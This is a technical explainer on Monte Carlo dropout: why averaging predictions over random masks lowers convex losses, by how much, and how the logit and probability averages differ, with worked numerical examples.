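# Dropout at Test Time: When Averaging over Random Masks Lowers Error, and by How Much

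## What does it mean to keep dropout on at test time?

Dropout is a method for training neural networks that sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple function, and passes on one number, its activation. Dropout is meant to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit chance patterns in its training examples and then do badly on new ones. Engineers normally switch dropout off when training ends, so the network gives the same output every time it receives the same input.

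Keeping dropout on at test time makes a network's prediction vary from run to run, because each run turns off a different random set of units. Averaging many runs gives a prediction that resembles the average of an ensemble of networks, but requires training only one. This method is usually called Monte Carlo dropout, after the general term for estimating an average by random sampling. Whether the averaged prediction has lower error depends on what it is compared with and how error is measured, so both need exact definitions.

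### A network with two hidden units

Suppose a network's hidden layer has two units, with activations 1 and 2 for some input. The output unit weights them by 2 and −0.5 and adds a constant of 1, so the output is 2·1 − 0.5·2 + 1 = 2.

Dropout multiplies each hidden activation by a random 0 or 1. The pattern of zeros and ones is the *mask*, and the probability of a 1 is the *keep probability*, p. (Many software libraries take the drop rate, 1 − p, instead.) With p = 0.5, dropout halves each unit's average activation, so the next layer receives smaller sums on average during training than it will once dropout is turned off. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, correct for this by multiplying the weights by p at test time. They also describe dividing the surviving activations by p during training and leaving the test weights alone, which they note is equivalent if the learning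 rate and starting weights are adjusted to match. The examples here use this second convention, so the first hidden unit, whose original activation is 1, passes on 2 half the time and 0 half the time, which still averages 1.

Two units have four possible masks, all equally likely at p = 0.5. The output is 3 with both units on, 5 with only the first on, −1 with only the second on, and 1, the constant, with both off. The mean of the four outputs is 2, the same as the output without dropout.

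A network with n droppable units has 2ⁿ masks, each of which gives a *masked network*, and all the masked networks share one set of weights. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout and described it as an efficient form of model averaging, because it trains a huge number of networks together, whereas training many networks separately takes a lot of computation. For prediction, Hinton and colleagues used a single "mean network" with every hidden unit on and the outgoing weights halved. Srivastava and colleagues also tried sampling masks for each test image and averaging the predictions.

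Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, compared this committee of masked networks with bagging, which trains separate models on random resamplings of the data and averages their predictions. Each bagged model has its own parameters and is trained until it is good at the task. Masked networks instead share their parameters, and the vast majority never receive a training step of their own. They work because training other masked networks also updates the weights they share.

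Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, named the test-time average "MC dropout". They acknowledged that earlier papers had presented the same calculation as model averaging, but they derived it as approximate Bayesian inference. The term has a different meaning in the older work of Srivastava and colleagues, who use "Monte-Carlo dropout" for ordinary training with random masks.

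### Random masks as random weights

Silencing a unit has the same effect on the next layer as setting all of that unit's outgoing weights to zero. In the example, the output weights (2, −0.5) become, after rescaling, (4, −1), (4, 0), (0, −1) or (0, 0), each with probability one quarter. So a trained network plus a rule for drawing masks is a probability distribution over weights, and every pass through the network draws one set of weights from it. Gal and Ghahramani write this for a whole layer as

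$$W = M \cdot \mathrm{diag}(z), \qquad z_j \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p),$$

where M is the fixed matrix of weights, each z_j is a random 0 or 1, and the product wipes out column j of the matrix whenever z_j is 0. (The rescaling by 1/p is left out of the formula.) Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, put it more generally: they hold the trained weights fixed and collect all the randomness of a pass into one random draw from a known probability law.

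The random noise can take forms other than switching off whole units. *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect* (Wan, Zeiler and colleagues, 2013) introduced DropConnect, which zeroes individual weights, so a unit can lose its link to one unit in the next layer and keep its link to another. Srivastava and colleagues tried multiplying each activation by a random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 1 and variance (1 − p)/p. This number has the same mean and variance as ordinary dropout's factor, which is 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. One can also add Gaussian noise directly to the trained weights.

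Any argument that needs only a fixed input and random weights therefore covers all these schemes. How well the individual masked networks perform, however, depends on whether the original network was trained with dropout. Training with dropout adjusts the weights to work with half the units missing. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out that one can switch dropout on in a model that somebody else has already trained, but if that training involved no dropout, the weights were never adjusted for missing units.

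### Three predictors

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_C of C classes into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_C}}.$$

With two classes, the softmax probabilities depend only on the difference z between the two logits, and softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the two-unit network outputs this difference, computed as the logit for class A minus the logit for class B. An output of 2 then means a probability of 0.88 for class A.

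Write p_m(x) for the probabilities that the network gives for input x under mask m. The simplest random prediction comes from one masked network: draw a mask, run the network once, and report p_m(x). In the example the probability of class A is 0.95, 0.99, 0.27 or 0.73, depending on the mask. The *mask average* draws K masks independently and takes the mean of the probabilities:

$$\bar p_K(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{m_k}(x).$$

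As K grows, this value converges to the exact average over all masks, which is 0.74 here. The *dropout-off pass* is the ordinary prediction, a single run with every unit on, and gives 0.88.

The last two numbers differ, even though the logits average to exactly 2 across the masks, because the sigmoid is nonlinear, so the mean of its values is not its value at the mean. Averaging the logits and then applying softmax would give the *renormalised geometric mean* of the members' probabilities, which equals the dropout-off pass exactly in this small network but only approximately in deep ones. "Mask average" here means the average of probabilities unless the text says otherwise. For a network that predicts a quantity, such as a price, it means the average of the outputs themselves.

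Published names for these predictions vary. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, call the dropout-off pass "standard dropout" and the mask average "MC dropout". Gardoș (2026), in *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*, lists the dropout-off pass, the single random pass and the mask average as separate test conditions. The single random pass is a control there that separates the effect of adding noise from the effect of averaging it out.

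### Computing the mask average

1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way and freeze the weights.
2. Put the whole network into evaluation mode, then switch only the dropout layers back to random behaviour.
3. Run the same input through the network K times with a fresh mask each time, applying softmax to the logits of every run.
4. Average the K sets of probabilities, and predict the class with the highest average.

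Step 2 guards against the common mistake of turning dropout on by putting the entire network back into training mode. This also affects batch normalisation, which many networks contain. A batch normalisation layer shifts and rescales activations by their mean and variance. In training mode it computes these statistics from the current batch, while in evaluation mode it uses fixed values stored during training. If the entire network is in training mode, the prediction for one image depends on which other images are in the batch, and in common software the stored values drift as well. The passes then no longer come from one fixed network with random masks. The two kinds of layer often sit side by side. For example, the network in *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) has a dropout layer after every batch normalisation.

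Averaging over K random masks takes K forward passes instead of one. Gal and Ghahramani averaged 50 passes in their experiments with convolutional networks, and Gardoș averaged 20. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software library for estimating uncertainty, uses 100. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) uses 200, and changing this to 50 or 500 had no significant effect on the results. The passes are independent, so they can run in parallel, and Gal and Ghahramani note that the waiting time then need not grow. The total amount of computation still grows, which matters on a machine that is already busy. Layers before the first dropout layer give the same result in every pass, so they need to be computed only once.

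The average varies less when it is taken over more passes. The *mask variance* is the variance of the output across masks for a fixed input and fixed weights. As Pim and Pryer explain, the variance of a K-pass average is the mask variance divided by K. In the two-unit network, the probability of class A has a standard deviation of 0.29 for a single pass and 0.04 for an average of 50 passes.

### Four ways to count an error

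A loss is a number that measures how bad one prediction is, given the true answer y. For a numerical prediction ŷ the usual choice is *squared error*, (y − ŷ)². Three losses are common for classifiers:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\log p_y, \qquad \text{Brier score} = \sum_{k=1}^{C} (p_k - y_k)^2,$$

$$\text{classification error} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the top-scoring class is } y,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

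Here p_y is the probability given to the true class, and y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. Cross-entropy, also known as log loss or negative log-likelihood, has no upper limit and becomes very large when a network gives the true class a probability near zero. The Brier score is squared error applied to probabilities and never exceeds 2. With two classes, many authors, including Gardoș, count only one of the two equal terms, which halves the score. Classification error depends only on which class has the highest probability, so a correct answer at 51% counts the same as one at 99%. Accuracy is one minus the average classification error over a test set.

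If class A is the true class, the two-unit network has these losses, with natural logarithms and the halved Brier score:

| Predictor | Probability of A | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One masked network (mean loss over the four masks) | 0.95, 0.99, 0.27 or 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Mask average (all four masks) | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Dropout-off pass | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0 |

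The losses in the first row are *average member losses*, the expected loss of one masked network drawn at random. The dropout-off pass has the lowest loss on this example only because it and the mask average both predict the correct class, and it is more confident. If the true class had been B, its cross-entropy would have been 2.13, compared with 1.33 for the mask average.

### Calibration and temperature

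A classifier is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Confidence here means the probability of the predicted class. To summarise the mismatch in one number, they sort n test predictions into M bins by confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*, or ECE:

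$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{M} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, acc_b the share of them that are correct and conf_b their mean confidence. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.9 and 48 of those are correct, an accuracy of 0.8. The other 40 have a mean confidence of 0.6, and 24 are correct, which is a perfect match. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6%.

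ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and a classifier with a low ECE can still be useless. On a test with two equally common classes, a program that ignores its input and always answers "A, 50%" has an ECE of zero. Cross-entropy and the Brier score penalise such a program, which is a good reason to report one of them alongside ECE.

The simplest way to fix a badly calibrated network is *temperature scaling*, which divides all the logits by one positive number T before the softmax. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 spreads them apart. One chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples held out from training. The order of the classes stays the same, so classification error does not change. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a statistical test that Cox published in 1958, and the method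 is now an option in scikit-learn, a widely used software library. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%.

Temperature scaling is an alternative to the mask average. It can also soften confident predictions, as the mask average tends to do, but it needs only one pass. In the two-unit network, a temperature of 2 lowers the dropout-off probability from 0.88 to 0.73, close to the mask average of 0.74.

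## Why does averaging lower a convex loss?

Averaging predictions over masks never gives a higher cross-entropy or squared error than the individual masks' predictions have on average. This follows from the convexity of the two losses alone, so it holds for every network and dataset. The argument is older than dropout. In *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, Mattei and Garreau (2023) trace the link between averaging and convex losses to work on decision theory from 1961.

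### The proof for one input

Suppose a network has three equally likely masks, which give the true class of a two-class problem probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01. Squared error here means (1 − p)², half the Brier score, where p is the probability given to the true class.

| | Mask 1 | Mask 2 | Mask 3 | Mean over the masks | Mask average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
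| Cross-entropy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 4.61 | 1.98 | 1.07 |
| Squared error | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.980 | 0.487 | 0.431 |

The last two columns differ in the order of the steps. The mean over the masks computes three losses and then averages them, while the mask average averages three probabilities and then computes one loss. The second order gives the lower number for both losses because both are convex. A loss L is convex if, for any two predictions p and q and any t between 0 and 1,

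$$L\bigl(tp + (1-t)q\bigr) \le t\,L(p) + (1-t)\,L(q).$$

A loss is convex if the straight line joining any two points on its graph never runs below the graph between them. Both −log p and (1 − p)² are convex.

Jensen's inequality extends the definition from two predictions to any number of them. For masks it takes the form

$$L\bigl(\mathbb{E}_m[p_m]\bigr) \le \mathbb{E}_m\bigl[L(p_m)\bigr],$$

where 𝔼ₘ is the average over masks. The left side is the loss of the mask average and the right side is the average member loss. The proof has three steps:

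1. Write p̄ for the mean prediction, and draw the tangent to the loss curve at p̄. A convex curve never drops below its tangent, so every mask satisfies L(p_m) ≥ L(p̄) + g·(p_m − p̄), where g is the slope of the tangent.
2. Average both sides over the masks. The term L(p̄) is the same for every mask, so it stays as it is.
3. The differences p_m − p̄ average to zero, because p̄ is the mean of the p_m. What remains is 𝔼ₘ[L(p_m)] ≥ L(p̄).

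In the example, the tangent to the cross-entropy curve at 0.343 has a height of 0.58 at the point 0.51 and 2.04 at the point 0.01. Its mean height over the three masks is 1.07, which equals the loss of the mask average. The actual losses at those points are 0.67, 0.67 and 4.61, all above the tangent, so their mean must be above 1.07. Most of the difference comes from the third mask, because cross-entropy is very high at its prediction of 0.01 and much lower at the three-mask average of 0.343.

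With more than two classes, a prediction is a list of probabilities and the tangent line becomes a flat surface, but the steps are the same. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the true class. The Brier score is a sum of one squared term per class, so it is convex because each term is. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which uses ensembles of neural networks to forecast El Niño, writes out this case and uses the name "Jensen gap" for the difference between the two sides of the inequality, which is the gain from averaging.

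Convexity is both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee of this kind. If a loss is not convex, then by definition some weighted average of two predictions has a higher loss than the average of their losses under the same weights.

### From one input to a dataset

The loss on a test set is the mean of the losses on its inputs. Jensen's inequality holds for each input separately, so adding up the N inequalities and dividing by N gives

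$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\bigl(\bar p(x_i), y_i\bigr) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_m\bigl[L\bigl(p_m(x_i), y_i\bigr)\bigr].$$

Baldi and Sadowski (2014), in *The Dropout Learning Algorithm*, point out that the examples need not come from the same distribution. The inequality therefore holds even when the test data are very different from the training data. It does not extend to measures that compare groups of predictions, such as expected calibration error, because these are not averages of a separate loss for each input.

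Averaging lowers the loss even if the labels are wrong, since no step of the proof uses the fact that y is the correct answer. If the other class were the true one in the three-mask example, the masks would give it probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.99. Their mean cross-entropy would be 0.48, and the cross-entropy of their average prediction would be 0.42. Averaging helps whichever class is true because the comparison is with a randomly chosen mask, and choosing at random between predictions that disagree is a poor way to predict.

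The mask average can have a higher loss than the best single mask. In the example, masks 1 and 2 each have a cross-entropy of 0.67, while the mask average has 1.07. As Mattei and Garreau note, the inequality only guarantees that the average does at least as well as the worst member. But nobody can pick the best mask for a new input without knowing the answer, and a mask that is best on one input may be bad on the next. Suppose one mask gives the true classes of two inputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.9. Each mask has a mean cross-entropy of 0.86 over the two inputs. The mask average gives the true class 0.55 both times, so its mean cross-entropy is 0.60, lower than that of either mask, even though the better mask has a lower loss on each input.

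### What the proof does not need

The proof holds for any fixed weights, however they were obtained. Baldi and Sadowski make a similar remark about their own analysis of dropout averaging, most of which applies to any set of weights, regardless of the training procedure or how far training has gone. If we switch on dropout in a network trained without it, or in one with random weights, the convex loss of the mask average will still be no higher than the average loss of the members.

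This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because it only ensures that the loss of the averaged prediction is no higher than the average loss of the individual masked networks. Without dropout training, those networks may perform terribly, and so may their average. Training with dropout improves the networks and so lowers this upper bound, but the inequality holds with or without it.

The loss only has to be convex in the network's output, which is the quantity we average. It does not have to be convex in the weights, and for a network with hidden layers it almost never is. So the proof does not cover averaging the weights of several networks and running the resulting network once.

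Averaging the weights of networks instead of their outputs can increase the loss. For example, a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, so for an input of 1 the output is uv. One copy has u = v = 1 and another has u = v = −1. Both output 1, so if 1 is the correct answer, both have zero loss. Averaging their outputs also gives 1, but averaging their weights gives u = v = 0, which outputs 0 and has a squared error of 1.

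*Beyond Interaction Capacity* (2026), a paper on predicting which links people will click, also warns that its version of the inequality does not directly apply to a running average of weights during training, or to a single "student" network trained to imitate an ensemble. The dropout-off pass also uses averaged weights, because the trained weights are the mean of the random settings that the masks produce. So Jensen's inequality does not, in general, bound the loss of the dropout-off pass from above or below.

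### Each extra mask helps, in expectation

The average so far has been over all the masks, but in practice one draws only K of them. The tangent argument also applies to any K predictions, so the loss of their average is at most the average of their losses. Averaging ten masks is therefore at least as good, in expectation, as using one, though this does not show that ten are better than nine.

To settle this, Mattei and Garreau write the average of K predictions in terms of smaller averages. Leave out each prediction in turn, average the remaining K − 1, and then average the K results. Every prediction has been left out exactly once, so all of them keep equal weight and the outcome is the original average. For three predictions a, b and c,

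$$\frac{a+b+c}{3} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{b+c}{2} + \frac{a+c}{2} + \frac{a+b}{2}\right).$$

The average of K predictions is thus itself an average of K smaller ensembles, and Jensen's inequality applies to it again:

$$L(\bar p_K) \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} L\bigl(\bar p_{-j}\bigr),$$

where p̄₋ⱼ is the average without prediction j. Removing a member at random can only raise the expected loss or leave it unchanged. In the three-mask example, the pairs have average probabilities of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.51 and a mean cross-entropy of 1.12, compared with 1.07 for all three.

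Up to this point nothing is random except the choice of which member to remove. The last step takes the expectation over the draw of the masks. If the masks are independent draws from the same distribution, it makes no difference which one is missing, and each leave-one-out average behaves exactly like an ordinary average of K − 1 masks. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(\bar p_K)\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(\bar p_{K-1})\bigr].$$

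Suppose we sample masks with replacement from the three in the example. The expected cross-entropy is 1.98 with one draw, 1.41 with two, 1.23 with three and 1.10 with ten. With more draws, it approaches 1.07, the value for the exact average over all masks, but never falls below it.

This holds in expectation, but adding a mask can raise the loss for a particular draw. If the first two masks both give the correct class a probability of 0.51 and the third gives it 0.01, adding the third to the average raises the cross-entropy from 0.67 to 1.07.

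Marshall and Proschan proved the theorem in 1965 in a setting unrelated to ensembles, and machine-learning researchers rediscovered a version of it in 2016 while working on generative models. Mattei and Garreau checked it on Monte Carlo dropout. They trained a small convolutional network, with half the units dropped in its fully connected layers, to tell melanomas from a benign skin growth, using 1,548 images for training and 443 for testing. Over 500 repetitions, the mean test cross-entropy fell steadily as K grew. It fell both on the images that a very large mask average classifies correctly and on those it gets wrong, as it should if the theorem holds for every image. Accuracy on the whole test set showed no such steady pattern. In the 2026 lecture *Ensembles in machine learning*, Mattei says more generally that dropout ensembles do very well on cross-entropy and are "a bit less impressive"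 on accuracy.

#### When the order of the members matters

The theorem needs the predictions to be *exchangeable*, a condition slightly weaker than independence. Predictions are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. This holds for predictions from independent masks drawn from one distribution. It also holds for masks drawn without repeats, which are not independent because each draw rules out the masks already used. It does not hold if the first prediction always comes from the dropout-off pass and the rest come from random masks, because shuffling can move the dropout-off prediction out of first place.

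Adding a member to the average can raise the expected loss even if every member has the same distribution on its own. Mattei and Garreau give a counterexample in which the first two members, a and b, are independent and the third is a copy of a. The average of all three is then (2a + b)/3. The average of the first two, (a + b)/2, is the midpoint of (2a + b)/3 and (a + 2b)/3, which have the same distribution. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the first two therefore has a lower expected loss than the average of all three. With the three masks from before, adding the third member raises the expected cross-entropy from 1.41 to 1.43. This would happen in a program that accidentally reset its random number generator after two passes, because the third pass would use the same mask as the first.

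### Which averages the proof covers

One can average a classifier's predictions in at least two ways, as probabilities or as logits. Averaging the logits is equivalent to taking the renormalised geometric mean of the probabilities. The tangent argument applies to any averaged quantity in which the loss is convex.

Cross-entropy passes both tests. As a function of the true class's probability it is −log p. As a function of the logits it is

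$$-\log p_y = \log\bigl(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_C}\bigr) - z_y,$$

where the first term is a standard convex function and the second is linear. For two classes the first term reduces to log(1 + e^z), the "softplus" function, and this is the form in which *Beyond Interaction Capacity* proves the inequality for averaged logits. Both kinds of average therefore have a cross-entropy no higher than the average member loss.

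Squared error passes only the first test. Take two masks that give the true class probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5:

| | Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss of the two masks | 0.001 and 0.5 | 3.80 | 0.62 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.251 | 1.38 | 0.56 |
| Renormalised geometric mean | 0.031 | 3.48 | 0.94 |

The geometric mean necessarily lowers the cross-entropy, but its squared error is 50% higher than the average of the two masks' squared errors. The mask with 0.001 has a logit of −6.9 and the mask with 0.5 has a logit of 0, so the midpoint of −3.5 is still a confident wrong answer. Squared error is nearly flat at such low logits, so moving from 0.001 to 0.031 barely reduces it, while moving from 0.5 to 0.031 increases it a great deal.

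This contradicts a claim in Baldi and Sadowski's conference paper, *Understanding Dropout*, that for any convex error function, the mean, the geometric mean and the renormalised geometric mean all have a lower error than the models have on average. The proof appears in their later journal article and relies on the rule that a convex function of an increasing function is convex, which is false. For example, f(x) = x is convex and √x is increasing, but f(√x) = √x is not convex. The proof instead needs the error to be convex as a function of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which for two classes is the difference between the logits.

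Cross-entropy meets this condition, but squared error meets it only in part. Differentiating (1 − σ(z))² twice shows that it is convex where the true class has a probability above one third and concave below that. Averaging logits therefore cannot raise the squared error above the members' mean if every mask gives the true class more than a third. If every mask gives it less than a third, averaging logits can never lower the error below that mean, and raises it whenever the masks disagree. The mistake has little effect on Baldi and Sadowski's main purpose, because they use cross-entropy for classification. For regression they use squared error with linear outputs, where the ordinary mean applies.

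A method without this guarantee can still work in practice. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that runs a language model several times on the same forecasting question and combines the answers. On 400 questions, averaging the logits scored slightly better than averaging the probabilities, on a measure derived from the Brier score.

#### Between and beyond the two means

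Both means are power means. A power mean of order r raises the probabilities to the power r, averages them, takes the r-th root and rescales the results to sum to one. Order 1 is the ordinary mean, and the limit at order 0 is the renormalised geometric mean. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* that every order from 0 to 1 gives a cross-entropy no higher than the average member loss, and that every order outside this range gives a higher one for some predictions.

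Their proof is especially simple for order 0. Let Z be the sum of the geometric means over all classes. Dividing each geometric mean by Z turns them into probabilities, so the cross-entropy of the result is the average member loss plus log Z. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean of the same numbers, and the ordinary means add up to one, so Z is at most one and log Z is zero or negative. In the last example, Z is 0.73 and log Z is −0.32, which is the whole drop from 3.80 to 3.48.

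Taking the minimum or the maximum of the probabilities corresponds to the two infinite orders, and both can do harm:

- **Minimum.** Two models give the true class of a two-class problem 0.9 and 0.01. After rescaling, the minimum rule gives it 0.09, with a cross-entropy of 2.40, while the models average 2.36.
- **Maximum.** Two models both give the true class 0.9, and divide the rest between two wrong classes as 0.03 and 0.07, or the reverse. The maximum rule keeps 0.07 for both wrong classes, so rescaling pushes the true class down to 0.87 although the models agreed on it.

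Razafindralambo and colleagues also tested the family on ensembles of ten separately trained networks. Averaging with any order from 0 to 1 gave a lower cross-entropy than the individual networks on all three datasets. The best order was between 0.3 and 0.5 for images of skin lesions, between 0.6 and 1 for film reviews, and about 1.4, outside the safe range, for CIFAR-100, so neither the geometric nor the ordinary mean is better everywhere. Warde-Farley and colleagues had compared the two means in dropout ensembles by classification performance and concluded that the geometric mean was a suitable replacement for the ordinary one.

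*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to match the average to the loss. It studies how to combine several experts' forecasts, and pairs squared error with the ordinary mean and cross-entropy with the renormalised geometric mean. Each pairing gives the largest improvement over a randomly chosen expert that can be guaranteed without knowing the outcome, and the improvement is the same whatever the outcome. In the three-mask example, the geometric mean lowers the cross-entropy by 0.28 whichever class is true. The ordinary mean lowers it by 0.91 if the true class is the one to which the third mask gave 0.01, but by only 0.06 if it is the other class.

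## How large can the gain from averaging be?

Jensen's inequality shows that the gain from averaging is never negative for a convex loss, but not how large it is. The size depends on how much the masked networks' predictions differ and on how strongly the loss curves over the range of those predictions. Squared error has the same curvature everywhere, so its gain depends only on how much the predictions differ.

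### Squared error

Let f_m be the output under mask m, f̄ the mean output over all masks, and V the mask variance, which is the mean of (f_m − f̄)². For a true answer y, the error of one masked network expands to

$$(f_m - y)^2 = (\bar f - y)^2 + 2(\bar f - y)(f_m - \bar f) + (f_m - \bar f)^2.$$

The deviations f_m − f̄ average to zero over the masks, so the middle term vanishes in the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}_m\bigl[(f_m - y)^2\bigr] = (\bar f - y)^2 + V.$$

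The left side is the average member loss and the first term on the right is the loss of the mask average, so the gain from averaging is V.

The two-unit network described at the start has outputs of 3, 5, −1 and 1, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 5. Suppose it predicts a quantity whose true value is 4. The four squared errors are 1, 1, 25 and 9, with a mean of 9, and the mask average has a squared error of 4. If the true value is 10, the mean squared error is 69 and the mask average has a squared error of 64. The gain is 5 in both cases, equal to the variance.

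This result is called the ambiguity decomposition because Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, used "ambiguity" for the variance among the members of an ensemble. Their version covers any finite set of predictions, so it also applies to K particular passes through a network. The squared error of the average output equals the mean squared error of the K outputs minus their variance around that average.

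V does not depend on y, so one can measure the gain on unlabelled inputs. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training examples. They trained five networks to imitate a square wave, starting from a single example and adding one at a time. Drawing 800 random inputs at each step and adding the one on which the networks disagreed most led to significantly lower error than adding random examples. Strong disagreement is a sign of error because V can never exceed the average member loss. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, since all the members may be wrong in the same way.

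For a network with several outputs, V is the sum of the variances of the outputs. The gain in Brier score from averaging probabilities is therefore the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. With two classes and the halved score, the gain is the variance of either class's probability. When the two-unit network acts as a classifier, this variance is 0.083, the difference between the average member's score of 0.152 and the mask average's score of 0.069.

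### How many masks are enough?

The average of K independent masks varies around f̄ with variance V/K, so its expected squared error is (f̄ − y)² + V/K. Subtracting this from the average member loss gives

$$\text{expected gain with } K \text{ masks} = \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Bigr)V.$$

The last column below applies this to the two-unit network with a true value of 4.

| Masks K | Share of V gained | Expected squared error in the example |
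|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 6.5 |
| 5 | 80% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 90% | 4.5 |
| 50 | 98% | 4.1 |
| All masks | 100% | 4.0 |

Going from K − 1 masks to K lowers the expected error by V/(K(K − 1)). The second mask lowers it by V/2, the tenth by V/90 and the fiftieth by V/2450, while each requires one more forward pass.

The last few percent of the possible gain matter more when V is a larger share of the average member loss. If V is 20% of that loss, more averaging could still lower the loss by 2% of its original value after ten masks, and by 0.4% after fifty. If V is only 1%, no number of masks can lower the loss by more than 1%. *Calibrated and uncertain?* found no significant effect from replacing 200 passes with 50 or 500. The formula makes this unsurprising, since for squared error 50 passes capture 98% of the possible gain, 200 capture 99.5% and 500 capture 99.8%.

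Mattei and Garreau prove a similar result for other losses, as long as the loss curves by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Their condition, *strong convexity*, adds a term to the definition of convexity. For some positive number μ, every pair of predictions p and q and every t between 0 and 1 must satisfy

$$L\bigl(tp + (1-t)q\bigr) \le t\,L(p) + (1-t)\,L(q) - \mu\,t(1-t)\,\lVert p - q\rVert^2.$$

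For a smooth loss of one variable, the largest possible μ is half the smallest second derivative. Squared error has μ = 1, and the two sides are then equal. Theorem 4 of Mattei and Garreau states that for exchangeable predictions with total variance V and correlation ρ,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(\bar p_K)\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(\bar p_{K-1})\bigr] - \frac{\mu}{K(K-1)}\,(1-\rho)\,V.$$

The proof again writes the average of K predictions as an average of the K leave-one-out averages. Strong convexity then guarantees an improvement of μ times the expected squared distance between an average of K − 1 predictions and the average of all K. For independent masks, ρ is 0 and this expected squared distance is V/(K(K − 1)). If every pass used the same mask, ρ would be 1 and the guaranteed improvement would be zero.

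Because 1/(k(k − 1)) equals 1/(k − 1) − 1/k, everything cancels except 1 − 1/K when we add the steps from k = 2 to K. The total gain is therefore at least μ(1 − 1/K)V, with equality for squared error.

The theorem requires the predictions to have finite variance. Mattei and Garreau give the example of predictions drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which has such heavy tails that the average of any number of draws is as spread out as a single draw. Averaging such predictions gains nothing under any loss. A network with finitely many masks always gives predictions with finite variance, so this can only happen with continuous noise.

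For losses other than squared error, averaging over K masks can capture more or less than 1 − 1/K of the possible gain. In the earlier example with three masks, averaging two random draws captures 63% of the possible cross-entropy gain if the true class is the one the third mask gave probability 0.01, and 46% if it is the other class.

### Bounds from curvature

Suppose the second derivative of a loss lies between a and b over the whole range of the masks' predictions. Subtracting (a/2)p² from the loss lowers its second derivative by a, which leaves a function that is still convex. Jensen's inequality for that function is

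$$\mathbb{E}_m[L(p_m)] - \tfrac{a}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_m[p_m^2] \;\ge\; L(\bar p) - \tfrac{a}{2}\,\bar p^{\,2}.$$

Moving the squared terms to one side turns them into (a/2)V. The function (b/2)p² − L(p) is also convex, and the same steps give an upper limit. Together,

$$\frac{aV}{2} \;\le\; \text{gain from averaging} \;\le\; \frac{bV}{2}.$$

For squared error, a and b are both 2, so both limits equal V. Averaging over K masks instead of all of them multiplies both limits by 1 − 1/K. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (Audhkhasi, Sethy and colleagues, 2013) gives an approximate decomposition of this kind for any loss that has a second derivative.

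#### Averaging logits

With two classes, the second derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit difference z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is at most 1/4. The gain from averaging logits is therefore at most one eighth of the variance of z. In the two-unit network, that variance is 5, so the gain can be at most 0.63. The actual gain is 0.29.

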